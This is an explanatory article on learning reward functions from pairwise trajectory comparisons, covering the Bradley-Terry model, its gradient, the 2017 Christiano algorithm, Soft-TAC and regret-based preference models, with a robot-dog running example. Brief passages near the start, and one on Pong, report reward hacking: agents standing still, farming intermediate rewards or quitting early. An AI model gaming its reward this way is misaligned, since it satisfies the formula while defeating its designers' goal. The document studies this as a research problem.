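# Learning a reward function from pairwise trajectory comparisons: the Bradley-Terry objective and its label cost

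## Why ask people to compare trajectories instead of writing a reward?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, when nobody has written its goal as a formula. A person watches two short recordings of the agent's behaviour and says which is better. An algorithm uses many such answers to fit a reward function, which gives a number to each step of behaviour. The agent then learns by trial and error to get a high total. Researchers first tried the method on small control problems and simple robots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces how it grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback, the wider family of techniques that helped to shape large language models.

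### Basic terms

Suppose we want a four-legged home robot to walk naturally and quietly. The robot is the agent. Its state is its situation at one instant, including the angle and speed of every joint, which feet touch the floor, and how far the body leans. (Sensors rarely capture all of this, so many papers use the term "observation" instead.) An action is one command to the motors, and the policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state, today usually a neural network. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that the robot passes through, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, which a person can watch as a clip of a second or two. In *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot* (Watanabe, Miki and colleagues, 2025), Sony's robot dog aibo receives a hundred commands per second, so a two-second segment holds two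 hundred steps.

A reward function $r(s, a)$ assigns a number to each step. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize, on average, the total reward of a trajectory, $\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$, often giving later steps slightly less weight. The reward function is the learning algorithm's only information about the goal, so more training will not correct a reward function that misdescribes it.

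### Writing, demonstrating, scoring

The usual way to convey a goal is to write the reward function by hand. Watanabe and colleagues did this for the quiet half of the example, because aibo's owners had complained about the noise of its steps. They penalised the speed at which a foot hits the ground, as a stand-in for loudness. Their reward has fourteen terms, of which two are for following the commanded velocity and the rest are for things such as torque, slipping and tilting. At first, training either failed to converge or produced a robot that stood still, because standing still makes no noise. They avoided this by training in two stages. The robot first learned to walk with a weight of −5 on foot contact speed, and once it followed commands well enough, they raised the weight to −25. The final policy was quieter than both of Sony's controllers, but it was the worst of all the tested policies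 at climbing a slope.

People can write a reward for quietness, with some effort, because loudness has a measurable proxy. Naturalness is harder, and engineers who want it tend to list what looks unnatural. The reward in *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) includes "style rewards" against stomping, foot slippage, jumping gaits and tilted bodies, within a weighted sum of 14 terms for one robot and 16 for another. For the 23-term walking reward in *Shape Your Body* (2026), somebody has to choose every coefficient, and the values are as far apart as 0.0001 and 20.

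The robot that stood still is a mild case of reward hacking, in which behaviour earns a high reward under the formula but misses its purpose. Kaufmann and colleagues list other cases, in which agents gather intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal or quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Any gap between the formula and the goal matters more the harder an algorithm maximises the formula.

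Instead of writing a reward, a person could demonstrate the behaviour. In imitation learning the agent copies the demonstrated actions, and in inverse reinforcement learning an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain them. Both need someone who can demonstrate the behaviour, and few people could work the twelve leg motors of a robot dog well enough to make it walk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem for robots with many degrees of freedom and a very non-human shape. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) is motivated by swarm robotics, where demonstration is even harder because the goal concerns the swarm as a whole and nobody knows what any single robot should do. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that even good demonstrations generally do not determine a single reward function, and that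 the agent struggles to do better than its teacher. People also often demonstrate something other than what they would want from a machine.

That leaves scoring, where a person watches a clip and gives it, say, 7 out of 10. But one rater's 7 is another's 5, and the same rater's scale may drift over an afternoon. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured how much this matters in seven experiments with 100 online workers each. They randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then turned the numerical answers into comparisons, by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted errors in both groups.

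| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
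| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing did better than scoring on every task, though only slightly for taglines. (Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement between workers.) Some of the time saved may come from the pairing itself, since a worker who takes questions two at a time gives fewer answers. The difference in errors suggests that people don't compare two things by first scoring each in their heads. If they did, the scores would contain all the information in the comparisons, and the workers who gave numbers should have done at least as well.

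However, a comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values. Shah and colleagues found that with $n$ answers about $d$ items, the squared error per item shrinks in proportion to $d\sigma^2/n$ for both scores and comparisons, where $\sigma$ is the noise in a single answer, but the constants differ. Comparisons therefore give more accurate estimates only when they are sufficiently less noisy than scores, and the researchers advise checking that first on a few items with known answers.

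None of the seven tasks involved movement. More recent support comes from image captioning, where Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* that eight raters agreed with one another more when they made comparisons than when they gave ratings. For robots and games, Christiano and colleagues report only that people found comparisons easier than ratings in some domains, and that comparisons were as useful for learning.

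### What a comparison asks of a person

The owner of a robot dog may be able to tell which of two clips looks better without being able to program the robot, steer its legs or say what makes its gait look stiff. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli observe in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* that such a judge need not even share a language with the agent and only has to recognise differences between the performances shown. A goal that people can recognise but cannot write down is a tacit objective, and goals of this kind are the main argument for learning from comparisons. Whether natural walking is such a goal is disputed, since people may be able to put it into words.

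Nobody can sit beside the robot throughout its training, though. The learning algorithm needs a reward at every step, and Christiano and colleagues estimate that such systems require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The method therefore learns a reward function from a limited number of human answers. The person compares two segments in each query, and an algorithm fits a reward model, an estimate of the reward function, to the answers, which researchers call preference labels. The reward model can then supply a reward for every step of training with no further human effort.

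### The Bradley-Terry model

Getting from "this one is better" to numbers takes a statistical model, and the usual choice comes from the ranking of competitors. Give each chess player $i$ a positive strength $p_i$. The Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who presented it in 1952, puts the chance that player $i$ beats player $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

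A player with three times the opponent's strength wins three games in four. Only the ratio of strengths matters, so doubling everyone's strength changes nothing. With the score $s_i = \log p_i$ in place of the strength, the formula takes its logistic form:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

The chance of winning depends on the difference between the two scores. It is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 for the higher scorer as the gap widens. Elo ratings in chess use the same model on a different scale, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in strength. A lead of 200 points gives a winning chance of about 76%.

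In practice, statisticians use the model to estimate scores from results. Suppose Ana wins three of her four games against Ben, and Ben wins two of his three against Cem. These results are most likely if Ana is three times as strong as Ben and Ben is twice as strong as Cem. Ana is then six times as strong as Cem and should win six of every seven games between them, although they have never played each other. This inference assumes that one number per player is enough. The model cannot represent a cycle in which Ana usually beats Ben, Ben usually beats Cem and Cem usually beats Ana.

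The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a closely related model of human judgement in 1927. Each thing has a perceived value that fluctuates from one look to the next, and a person picks whichever seems greater at that moment. If the fluctuations follow a normal curve with the same spread for everything, the chance of choosing $i$ over $j$ is $\Phi((s_i - s_j)/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the noise in the comparison. Replacing the normal curve with a logistic one gives the Bradley-Terry model. Thurstone soon extended his method from weights and handwriting to attitudes, which have no physical measure, as is arguably true of the naturalness of a gait.

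Researchers still use the model in this plain form to judge movement. In *Triangular Resampling for Long-Horizon Motion Generation* (2026), people compared three motion generators on 30 prompts, making 270 choices about motion quality. The fitted scores were 0.302, −0.030 and −0.272, which implies that viewers would pick the best generator over the weakest about 64% of the time. Three scores are enough to identify the best generator, but a robot in training keeps producing behaviour that nobody has compared, so it needs a rule that can score new segments. Preference-based reinforcement learning scores each segment by its summed reward and adjusts the reward function until the Bradley-Terry probabilities match people's answers as well as possible.

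### The work before 2017

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the field to two groups working independently in 2011. One of them, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), tested the approach in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* on a single robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. A year later, the same researchers designed *APRIL* to need fewer answers from the expert. The robot shows a whole trajectory, the expert says whether it beats the best one so far, and the robot updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and chooses what to show next. The estimate is a weighted sum of features, each of which is the share of time the robot spends in one kind of situation. A clustering algorithm builds these features from the robot's sensor and motor data, although Christiano and colleagues later described them as hand-coded. On two small simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up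 a hill and choosing doses in a cancer treatment, *APRIL* needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which had an expert's complete trajectory to learn from.

Wilson and colleagues replaced whole trajectories with pairs of short ones that start from the same state and often last only ten steps. In their Thurstone-type model, which uses a normal curve, the expert tends to prefer the run closer to what an unknown ideal policy would have done. They used hand-designed features and policies with at most 100 parameters. On their own version of the car problem, 50 selected queries did as well as more than 500 random ones, but selection hardly helped on a bicycle-balancing task.

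The low counts in both projects came from a scripted "expert", a program that answers queries from a goal it already knows, whereas real people make mistakes. *Programming by Feedback* (Schoenauer, Akrour and colleagues, 2014) describes a learner that allows for the user's limited competence.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and asked non-experts to make the comparisons. This let them train agents to control simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom and to play Atari games, without hand-engineered features. They estimated that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times the human effort, because people can judge a clip of a second or two quickly. They still asked people for several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task.

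For the owner of the robot dog, then, the method's appeal depends on what the fitting assumes about how people choose between clips, and on how many clips someone must watch before the robot walks as it should. A reward model built on a false assumption can teach the robot the wrong behavior, just as a badly written formula can.

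## How is a reward function fitted to the comparisons?

The fitting algorithm starts with a reward function, often a random one, and calculates which answers that function predicts. It then adjusts the function wherever the owner of the robot dog answered differently.

### From summed reward to a probability

Write $r_\theta(s, a)$ for the reward model, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable numbers. A segment $A$ of $k$ steps has the summed reward

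$$R_\theta(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} r_\theta(s_t^A, a_t^A).$$

Christiano and colleagues put this sum where the Bradley-Terry model has a chess player's score. The strength of a segment is then $e^{R_\theta(A)}$, and the chance that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(A)}}{e^{R_\theta(A)} + e^{R_\theta(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_\theta(A) - R_\theta(B))}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{R_\theta(A)}$ gives the logistic form on the right. If the two sums differ by 1, the model predicts that people will choose the segment with the higher sum 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. In a 200-step clip of aibo, an average advantage of 0.005 per step adds up to a difference of 1.

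Summing the rewards over a clip gives every step equal weight, so a stumble near the end lowers the total as much as one at the start. Christiano and colleagues describe this as modelling a person who is indifferent about when things happen. Some researchers dispute that people choose by summed reward at all, most directly in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022).

The formula uses only the difference between the two sums, so adding 5 to the reward of every step, which adds $5k$ to both sums, doesn't change the prediction when the segments are equally long. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) explains that the fitted reward is therefore right only up to an added constant, even with unlimited data from people who follow the model exactly. The scale of the rewards does affect the predictions. For example, doubling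 every reward turns a 73% chance into 88%. But this doesn't change which policy is best, because a policy that maximises $r$ also maximises $2r$.

### The loss

A good reward function makes the answers that people actually gave likely. The model assigns a probability to each answer, and the probability of the whole set is the product of these. Statisticians prefer to work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and flip its sign so that smaller is better. With $P$ for $P(A \succ B)$ and a preference label $\mu$ that is 1 if the person chose $A$ and 0 if the person chose $B$, each query contributes

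$$L = -\big[\mu \log P + (1 - \mu)\log(1 - P)\big].$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. If the model gave the person's choice a 95% probability, the query adds 0.05 to the total. A 50% probability adds 0.69 and a 5% probability adds 3.0, so confident mistakes add by far the most.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) points out that fitting a reward function this way amounts to binary classification. The reward function is not itself a classifier, but the part worth keeping of a model trained to predict people's answers. The loss has hardly changed since 2017. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses it for reward models, and *RENEW* (2026) uses the same framework to improve a learned simulation of the world.

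### Ties

When a person calls two segments equal, the usual label is $\mu = \tfrac12$. The loss for that query is then smallest when the model predicts 50%, so fitting moves the two summed rewards closer together. Christiano and colleagues also let people answer "can't tell", and discarded those queries. In their instructions for a task with a swinging pendulum, they told contractors to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen in both clips, which is evidence of equal reward, and many "can't tell" answers where it was off the screen and there was no evidence to compare.

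The half-and-half label is a shortcut, because the Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes and their probabilities already add up to 1. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that counting a tie as half a win and half a loss violates the model's assumptions, but can work well if the goal is to estimate strengths and not probabilities. That is roughly the position in reward learning. The statistician Davidson proposed a proper third outcome in 1970. With strengths $p_A$ and $p_B$, he put the chance of a win for $A$ at

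$$\frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B + \nu\sqrt{p_A p_B}},$$

where $\nu$ measures how readily people say "equal". Ties are then most likely between equally strong items, and with $\nu = \tfrac12$ one in five such comparisons ends in one. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that a Bradley-Terry model with ties improves preference modelling, but its experiments had no human-labelled data that included ties. Whether the more exact model is worth the extra parameter for real labellers therefore remains open.

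### The gradient

To reduce the loss, the algorithm uses gradient descent: it works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each number in $\theta$, then moves all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it. Let $\Delta = R_\theta(A) - R_\theta(B)$. The logistic function has the convenient property that $dP/d\Delta = P(1 - P)$, so

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\mu(1 - P) + (1 - \mu)P = P - \mu.$$

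Only the prediction error is left. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta L = (P - \mu)\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t^A, a_t^A) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t^B, a_t^B)\right].$$

A step of size $\eta$ against the gradient changes $\theta$ by $\eta(\mu - P)$ times the bracket. If the person preferred $A$, this raises the reward along $A$ and lowers it along $B$. The update is small if the model had already given $A$ a 95% chance of being preferred, because the factor $\mu - P$ is then only 0.05. The factor is nineteen times as large if the model had given $A$ a 5% chance. After a tie, the update lowers the summed reward of the segment where it was higher and raises that of the other.

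All the steps in a segment share the same factor because the label applies to the whole segment. If the robot stomps once in a 200-step segment and the person prefers the other segment, the update also lowers the reward for the 199 harmless steps. Their reward rises again only through other comparisons in which similar steps appear in the preferred segment.

### A worked example

Take a reward model with two features, distance covered and hard footfalls. Segment $A$ covers 3 units of distance with 4 hard footfalls, so its summed features are $(3, 4)$. Segment $B$ covers less ground more softly, with $(2, 1)$. The weights start at $(1, 0)$, which rewards distance and ignores noise. The summed rewards are 3 and 2, and the model gives $B$ a chance of

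$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2 - 3)}} \approx 0.27.$$

The person prefers $B$. The prediction fell short by 0.73, and the features of $B$ minus those of $A$ are $(-1, -3)$. A step of size 0.1 gives

$$(1, 0) + 0.1 \times 0.73 \times (-1, -3) \approx (0.927, -0.219).$$

Further steps on the same comparison continue in the same direction:

| Steps taken | Weights | Summed reward of A | Summed reward of B | Chance of B | Loss |
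|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 1 | (0.927, −0.219) | 1.90 | 1.63 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 2 | (0.870, −0.389) | 1.05 | 1.35 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 3 | (0.828, −0.517) | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

After two steps, the model ranks the two clips as the owner did. The footfall weight moves three times as fast as the distance weight because the clips differ by three footfalls and only one unit of distance. The distance weight falls too, although the owner may well like a robot that covers more distance. This one answer doesn't rule out that the owner prefers $B$ because it covered less. A second comparison could correct that. If the owner prefers $(3, 1)$ to $(2, 1)$, the feature difference is $(1, 0)$, and the update raises only the distance weight.

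The steps would also never stop, because the predicted probability of $B$ approaches 1 without reaching it, so larger weights always lower the loss a little more. The same happens with a large set of labels whenever some reward function ranks every pair as the person did. In practice, training therefore needs some limit on the size of the weights.

### Linear rewards and logistic regression

The example used a linear reward, $r_w(s, a) = w \cdot \phi(s, a)$, where $\phi$ lists the features of a step and $w$ the weights. If $\Phi(A)$ stands for the features added up over segment $A$, the prediction becomes

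$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (\Phi(A) - \Phi(B))}}.$$

This is logistic regression on the difference between the two segments' features, without an intercept. An intercept would represent a tendency to choose whichever segment comes first. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) notes that the loss is convex. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, whatever the starting weights.

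Statisticians can also prove how quickly such a fit improves. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is linear in $d$ known features and that people answer as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error in the weights after $n$ comparisons is then at most

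$$C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on how large the rewards can get. Halving the error takes four times as many labels. The bound measures error only in directions where the compared trajectories differed. If every pair put to the owner had the same number of hard footfalls, the footfall weight could be anything, and the bound would still hold.

Poor coverage in the comparisons matters once an agent maximises the fitted reward. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four actions in which an agent that takes the action with the highest fitted reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best possible reward on average, no matter how many comparisons it has. An action that rarely appears in the comparisons can get a high estimate by chance, and the agent will then choose it. Zhu and colleagues instead use a pessimistic estimate, which lowers the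 estimated reward of actions that the data cover poorly. With this estimate, the shortfall in the same problem shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

### What a neural network changes

With a linear reward, someone has to think of features such as "hard footfalls" beforehand. Christiano and colleagues instead used a neural network that takes raw observations and actions. For simulated robots, it had two layers of 64 units each. For Atari games, a larger network took the last four screen images as input. The original rewards for the robot tasks were simple enough to write as a quadratic formula, but the researchers wanted a reward model that would also work for goals nobody had written down.

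When the reward function is a neural network instead of a linear model, the loss and the gradient formula stay the same. Backpropagation computes $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$, which measures how each weight affects the network's output. But the loss is no longer convex in the weights, and two networks with different random starting weights can fit the same labels equally well yet disagree about segments that nobody has compared. It is also harder to predict how an update will affect the reward for other states. Changing the footfall weight in the linear model changes the reward for every hard footfall by the same amount, while updating a network also changes the reward for other states that it represents similarly.

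The size of an update depends on how much the pair's features differ, as well as on the prediction error. In the worked example, a pair whose features differed only a tenth as much would have moved the weights a tenth as far for the same error. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in reward models for language models. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, updates grew with the distance between the network's internal representations of the two answers. Updates were weakest on reasoning problems, where a good answer and a bad one may differ by a single logical mistake. Scaling each pair's loss down by its distance, relative to a running average, improved reasoning scores by more than 5%. The paper did not study movement, but two gaits that differ only in how one foot lands would be a similar case.

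### The 2017 algorithm

To improve on the plain loss, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble, usually of three reward models, and averaged their outputs. Each model learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and as large as the full set. The models should disagree more where the labels leave the reward uncertain, so the algorithm used their disagreement to choose which clips to show people next.

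Christiano and colleagues held out a fraction $1/e$ of the comparisons for each model, about 37%, which is also the share that a same-size sample drawn with replacement leaves out on average. The held-out comparisons show whether the model generalises or has only memorised its training labels. To limit memorisation, they added a penalty on large weights ($\ell_2$ regularisation) and kept adjusting its strength so that the loss on held-out comparisons stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The penalty needs to be stronger when the ratio is above this range, because the model then fits the training comparisons much better than new ones, and it can be relaxed when the ratio is below. The penalty also stops the weights from growing without limit, as they do in the worked example.

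Another change allows for carelessness. In the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes die out as the gap between two segments widens. With a gap of 10 in summed reward, people should pick the worse clip about once in 22,000 queries. Real people press the wrong key more often than that, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the predicted probability to

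$$P' = 0.9P + 0.05.$$

With the allowance for mistaken answers, the predicted probability stays between 5% and 95%, so no single answer can add more than 3.0 to the loss. Without it, one mistaken answer on a pair with a reward gap of 10 would add about 10.

They also normalised the rewards before using them to train the agent, setting the mean to zero and the standard deviation to 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. They could shift the mean freely because the comparisons don't determine a constant added to every reward. They fixed the standard deviation because settings of the reinforcement learning algorithm, such as its learning rate, suit rewards of a particular size. They normalised each ensemble member's rewards separately before averaging, so a model with larger outputs could not dominate the average.

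The whole system runs as three processes at once, none of which waits for the others:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the summed reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of segments from the agent's recent trajectories and sends them to a person.
3. The reward models train on the comparisons collected so far, and the agent receives the updated version.

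In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy that moved at random. After that, the rate of queries at frame $T$ was proportional to $2{,}000{,}000/(T + 2{,}000{,}000)$, so it had halved after two million frames. For Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old labels on clumsy early play could not outweigh new ones on better play.

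People have to keep comparing trajectories during training because the agent keeps reaching situations that the early comparisons did not cover. Zhu and colleagues later demonstrated this weakness in their four-action problem. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points in the table-tennis game Pong but not to win any, and played the same volley over and over.

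Refitting the reward during training makes learning harder because the reward the agent is trying to maximize keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning algorithms that learn only from fresh experience. These cope better with a changing reward but need a great deal of experience. Lee and colleagues found a way to reuse old experience. Each time the reward model changes, their algorithm recalculates the reward of every step the agent has taken, which makes a stored step as useful as a new one.

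### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The 10% allowance limits the damage from wrong answers within the Bradley-Terry model. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, replace the loss itself. They start from a measure of agreement that *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced for checking a finished reward function against a person's preferences. The coefficient compares two sets of answers to the same queries, the person's and those implied by the summed rewards:

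$$\text{TAC} = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_r)(C + D + T_h)}}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the person agree, and $D$ is the number on which they disagree. $T_r$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and $T_h$ is the number that only the person called equal. The result ranges from −1 to 1. Without ties, it is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, so 0.6 means the reward function matches the person's answer on 80% of pairs. The formula comes from Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings.

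Muslimani and colleagues first tested whether the coefficient helps people who write rewards by hand. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad between two flags. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of trials if their designers had seen the coefficient after every change, and in 20% if they had not. The groups were very small, and in the group without the coefficient, one participant's reward accounted for all the successful landings. A higher coefficient also did not always mean better performance, since one reward with a coefficient of 0.68 never produced a landing on the pad, while another with 0.62 produced one every time. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), the coefficient reliably indicated which reward functions would do well only once the set of preferences had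 reached a certain size. The paper's main experiments used ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, which was probably too few.

Gradient descent cannot maximise the coefficient directly, because a count of agreements doesn't change when a weight moves by a tiny amount. Muslimani and colleagues therefore use a smooth version called Soft-TAC. If $d$ is the summed reward of the preferred segment minus that of the other, the loss for one query is

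$$L_{\text{Soft-TAC}} = 1 - \tanh(\alpha d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how sharply the loss changes around $d = 0$, and Muslimani and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$. The loss ranges from nearly 0, for a pair ranked correctly by a wide margin, to nearly 2, for a pair ranked wrongly by a wide margin, whereas cross-entropy has no upper bound. The labels are 1 and −1, with none for ties, and Muslimani and colleagues discarded tied pairs when they built their data from ratings.

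In practice, the losses differ in how strongly each query changes the reward model. In the cross-entropy gradient, the prediction error multiplies the difference between the two segments. The table shows the size of that multiplier for the plain loss, the 2017 version with its 10% allowance, and Soft-TAC.

| Gap $d$ in favour of the preferred segment | Plain cross-entropy | With 10% random answers | Soft-TAC |
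|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.0002 |

Plain cross-entropy adjusts the reward model most on the answers to which the model gave the lowest probability. With Soft-TAC, those answers have almost no effect, and the largest adjustments come from comparisons where the two trajectories have similar predicted rewards. This helps if the unlikely answers are mistakes or depend on something the reward model cannot represent, but it hurts if the person is right and the model is badly wrong. If the worked example had started from weights of $(5, 0)$, the first Soft-TAC step would have barely changed them.

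Muslimani and colleagues prove that mislabelled pairs don't change which reward function is best under Soft-TAC, provided that each label is more likely right than wrong and that the model can represent a reward function that ranks every pair correctly. The proof applies in the limit of very large $\alpha$, where the loss counts misranked pairs and has no slope for gradient descent to follow. With $\alpha = 1$, the theorem is more a motivation for the method than a guarantee that it tolerates mislabelled pairs.

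Soft-TAC also discards information about how much people disagree. Suppose many people answer the same query. Cross-entropy is lowest at a summed-reward gap of 0.41 if 60% choose $A$, and at 2.94 if 95% do, so the model can learn how much better $A$ is from the amount of disagreement. Under Soft-TAC, the loss for that query keeps falling as the gap grows whether the majority is narrow or unanimous.

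In the experiments, Soft-TAC's gains over plain cross-entropy were mostly modest. On Lunar Lander, with 148 preferences from one person, agents landed on the pad in 70% of trials with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target, the average score was −23.3 with Soft-TAC and −30.6 with cross-entropy, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the two losses did about equally well, and both reached only about 40% of the score of agents trained on the true reward. Muslimani and colleagues did not test the 2017 version with its 10% allowance, which also reduces the influence of surprising answers, so it is unclear how much of any gain that version would have achieved.

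The clearest difference came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the goal was to drive fast. Muslimani and colleagues learned only the weight for progress along the track and kept the rest of the reward fixed. The learned weight was 0.5 with cross-entropy and 7.0 with Soft-TAC, against a default of 1.0. Average lap times were 277.7 seconds with cross-entropy, 270.7 with Soft-TAC and 276.0 with the default. Muslimani and colleagues explain that some pairs contradicted the reward model at any weight, and that under cross-entropy their strong effect on the weight cancelled out the effect of the other pairs. A program had labelled the 1,429 pairs by lap time, so the contradictions were not human mistakes. The result shows that Soft-TAC will move a weight much further than cross-entropy when the data fit the model imperfectly, which helped here because more weight on progress made the cars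 faster.

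## When does the fitted reward match what people want?

The fitting procedure assumes that the owner of the robot dog prefers whichever clip has the higher summed reward, apart from random mistakes. If the owner judges clips in some other way, the algorithm can predict the answers fairly well and still learn the wrong reward function. Even if the assumption holds, different reward functions can predict the same answers but produce different behaviour.

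### Summed reward and regret

Summed reward counts only what happens within a clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of a car driving fast near a brick wall. In the first clip, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the second, the car escapes an imminent crash but scrapes the wall. The scrape lowers the second clip's summed reward, while the crash in the first would happen after the clip ends and so isn't counted. The summed-reward model therefore predicts that people will prefer the first clip.

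The paper proposes that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the actions fall short of the best possible ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s, a)$ the total it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and then acts as well as possible. The two are equal for an optimal action. For any other action, the difference is the cost of the mistake, and the regret of a segment adds up these costs:

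$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \big[V^*(s_t^A) - Q^*(s_t^A, a_t^A)\big].$$

Regret then replaces summed reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, with the sign reversed because less regret is better:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))}}.$$

If every action has a predictable result, the intermediate values cancel and the regret becomes

$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R(A) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big].$$

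People who choose by regret therefore consider the summed reward $R(A)$, as well as how good the agent's starting and ending positions were.

In the paper's main example, an agent on a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In one two-step segment the agent walks towards the goal, and in another it walks away. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If the agent starts five steps from the goal, where $V^* = -5$, walking towards the goal leaves it three steps away, and the regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. Walking away leaves it seven steps away, and the regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. The regret model therefore gives the first segment a 98% chance of being preferred.

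The two models make the same predictions if actions have predictable results and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The dispute is therefore mostly about short clips, which also made answers cheap to collect in 2017.

Comparing trajectories by regret is more demanding for people than comparing them by summed reward. They have to recognise good decisions, which is harder if they know little about the task. Where chance plays a part, they also have to prefer a good decision that turned out badly to a bad one that turned out well, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. The paper speculates that people can judge either way, depending on how they are asked.

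### Three settings in which summed reward falls short

Suppose people followed one of these models exactly and answered every possible query any number of times. The model identifies the reward, in the paper's sense, if every reward function that best fits those answers has the same optimal policies as the true one. The paper proves that the regret model always identifies the reward. A segment has zero regret, the lowest possible, exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the ranking reveals the best actions in every state. The summed-reward model can fail to identify the reward in three settings.

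The fitted reward can fail to match what people want if they never make mistakes. Suppose they can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. Gambling is the better choice, but it would be the worse one if the prize were 9. A person who always picks the trajectory with the higher summed reward gives the same answers in both cases, preferring winning to safety and safety to losing. Mistakes would help distinguish the cases, because people confuse two outcomes less often when their rewards are further apart. With these exact rewards, however, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will choose safety over winning about once in 60,000 queries when the prize is 11 and once in 8,000 when it is 9, and nobody will collect enough answers to detect that difference.

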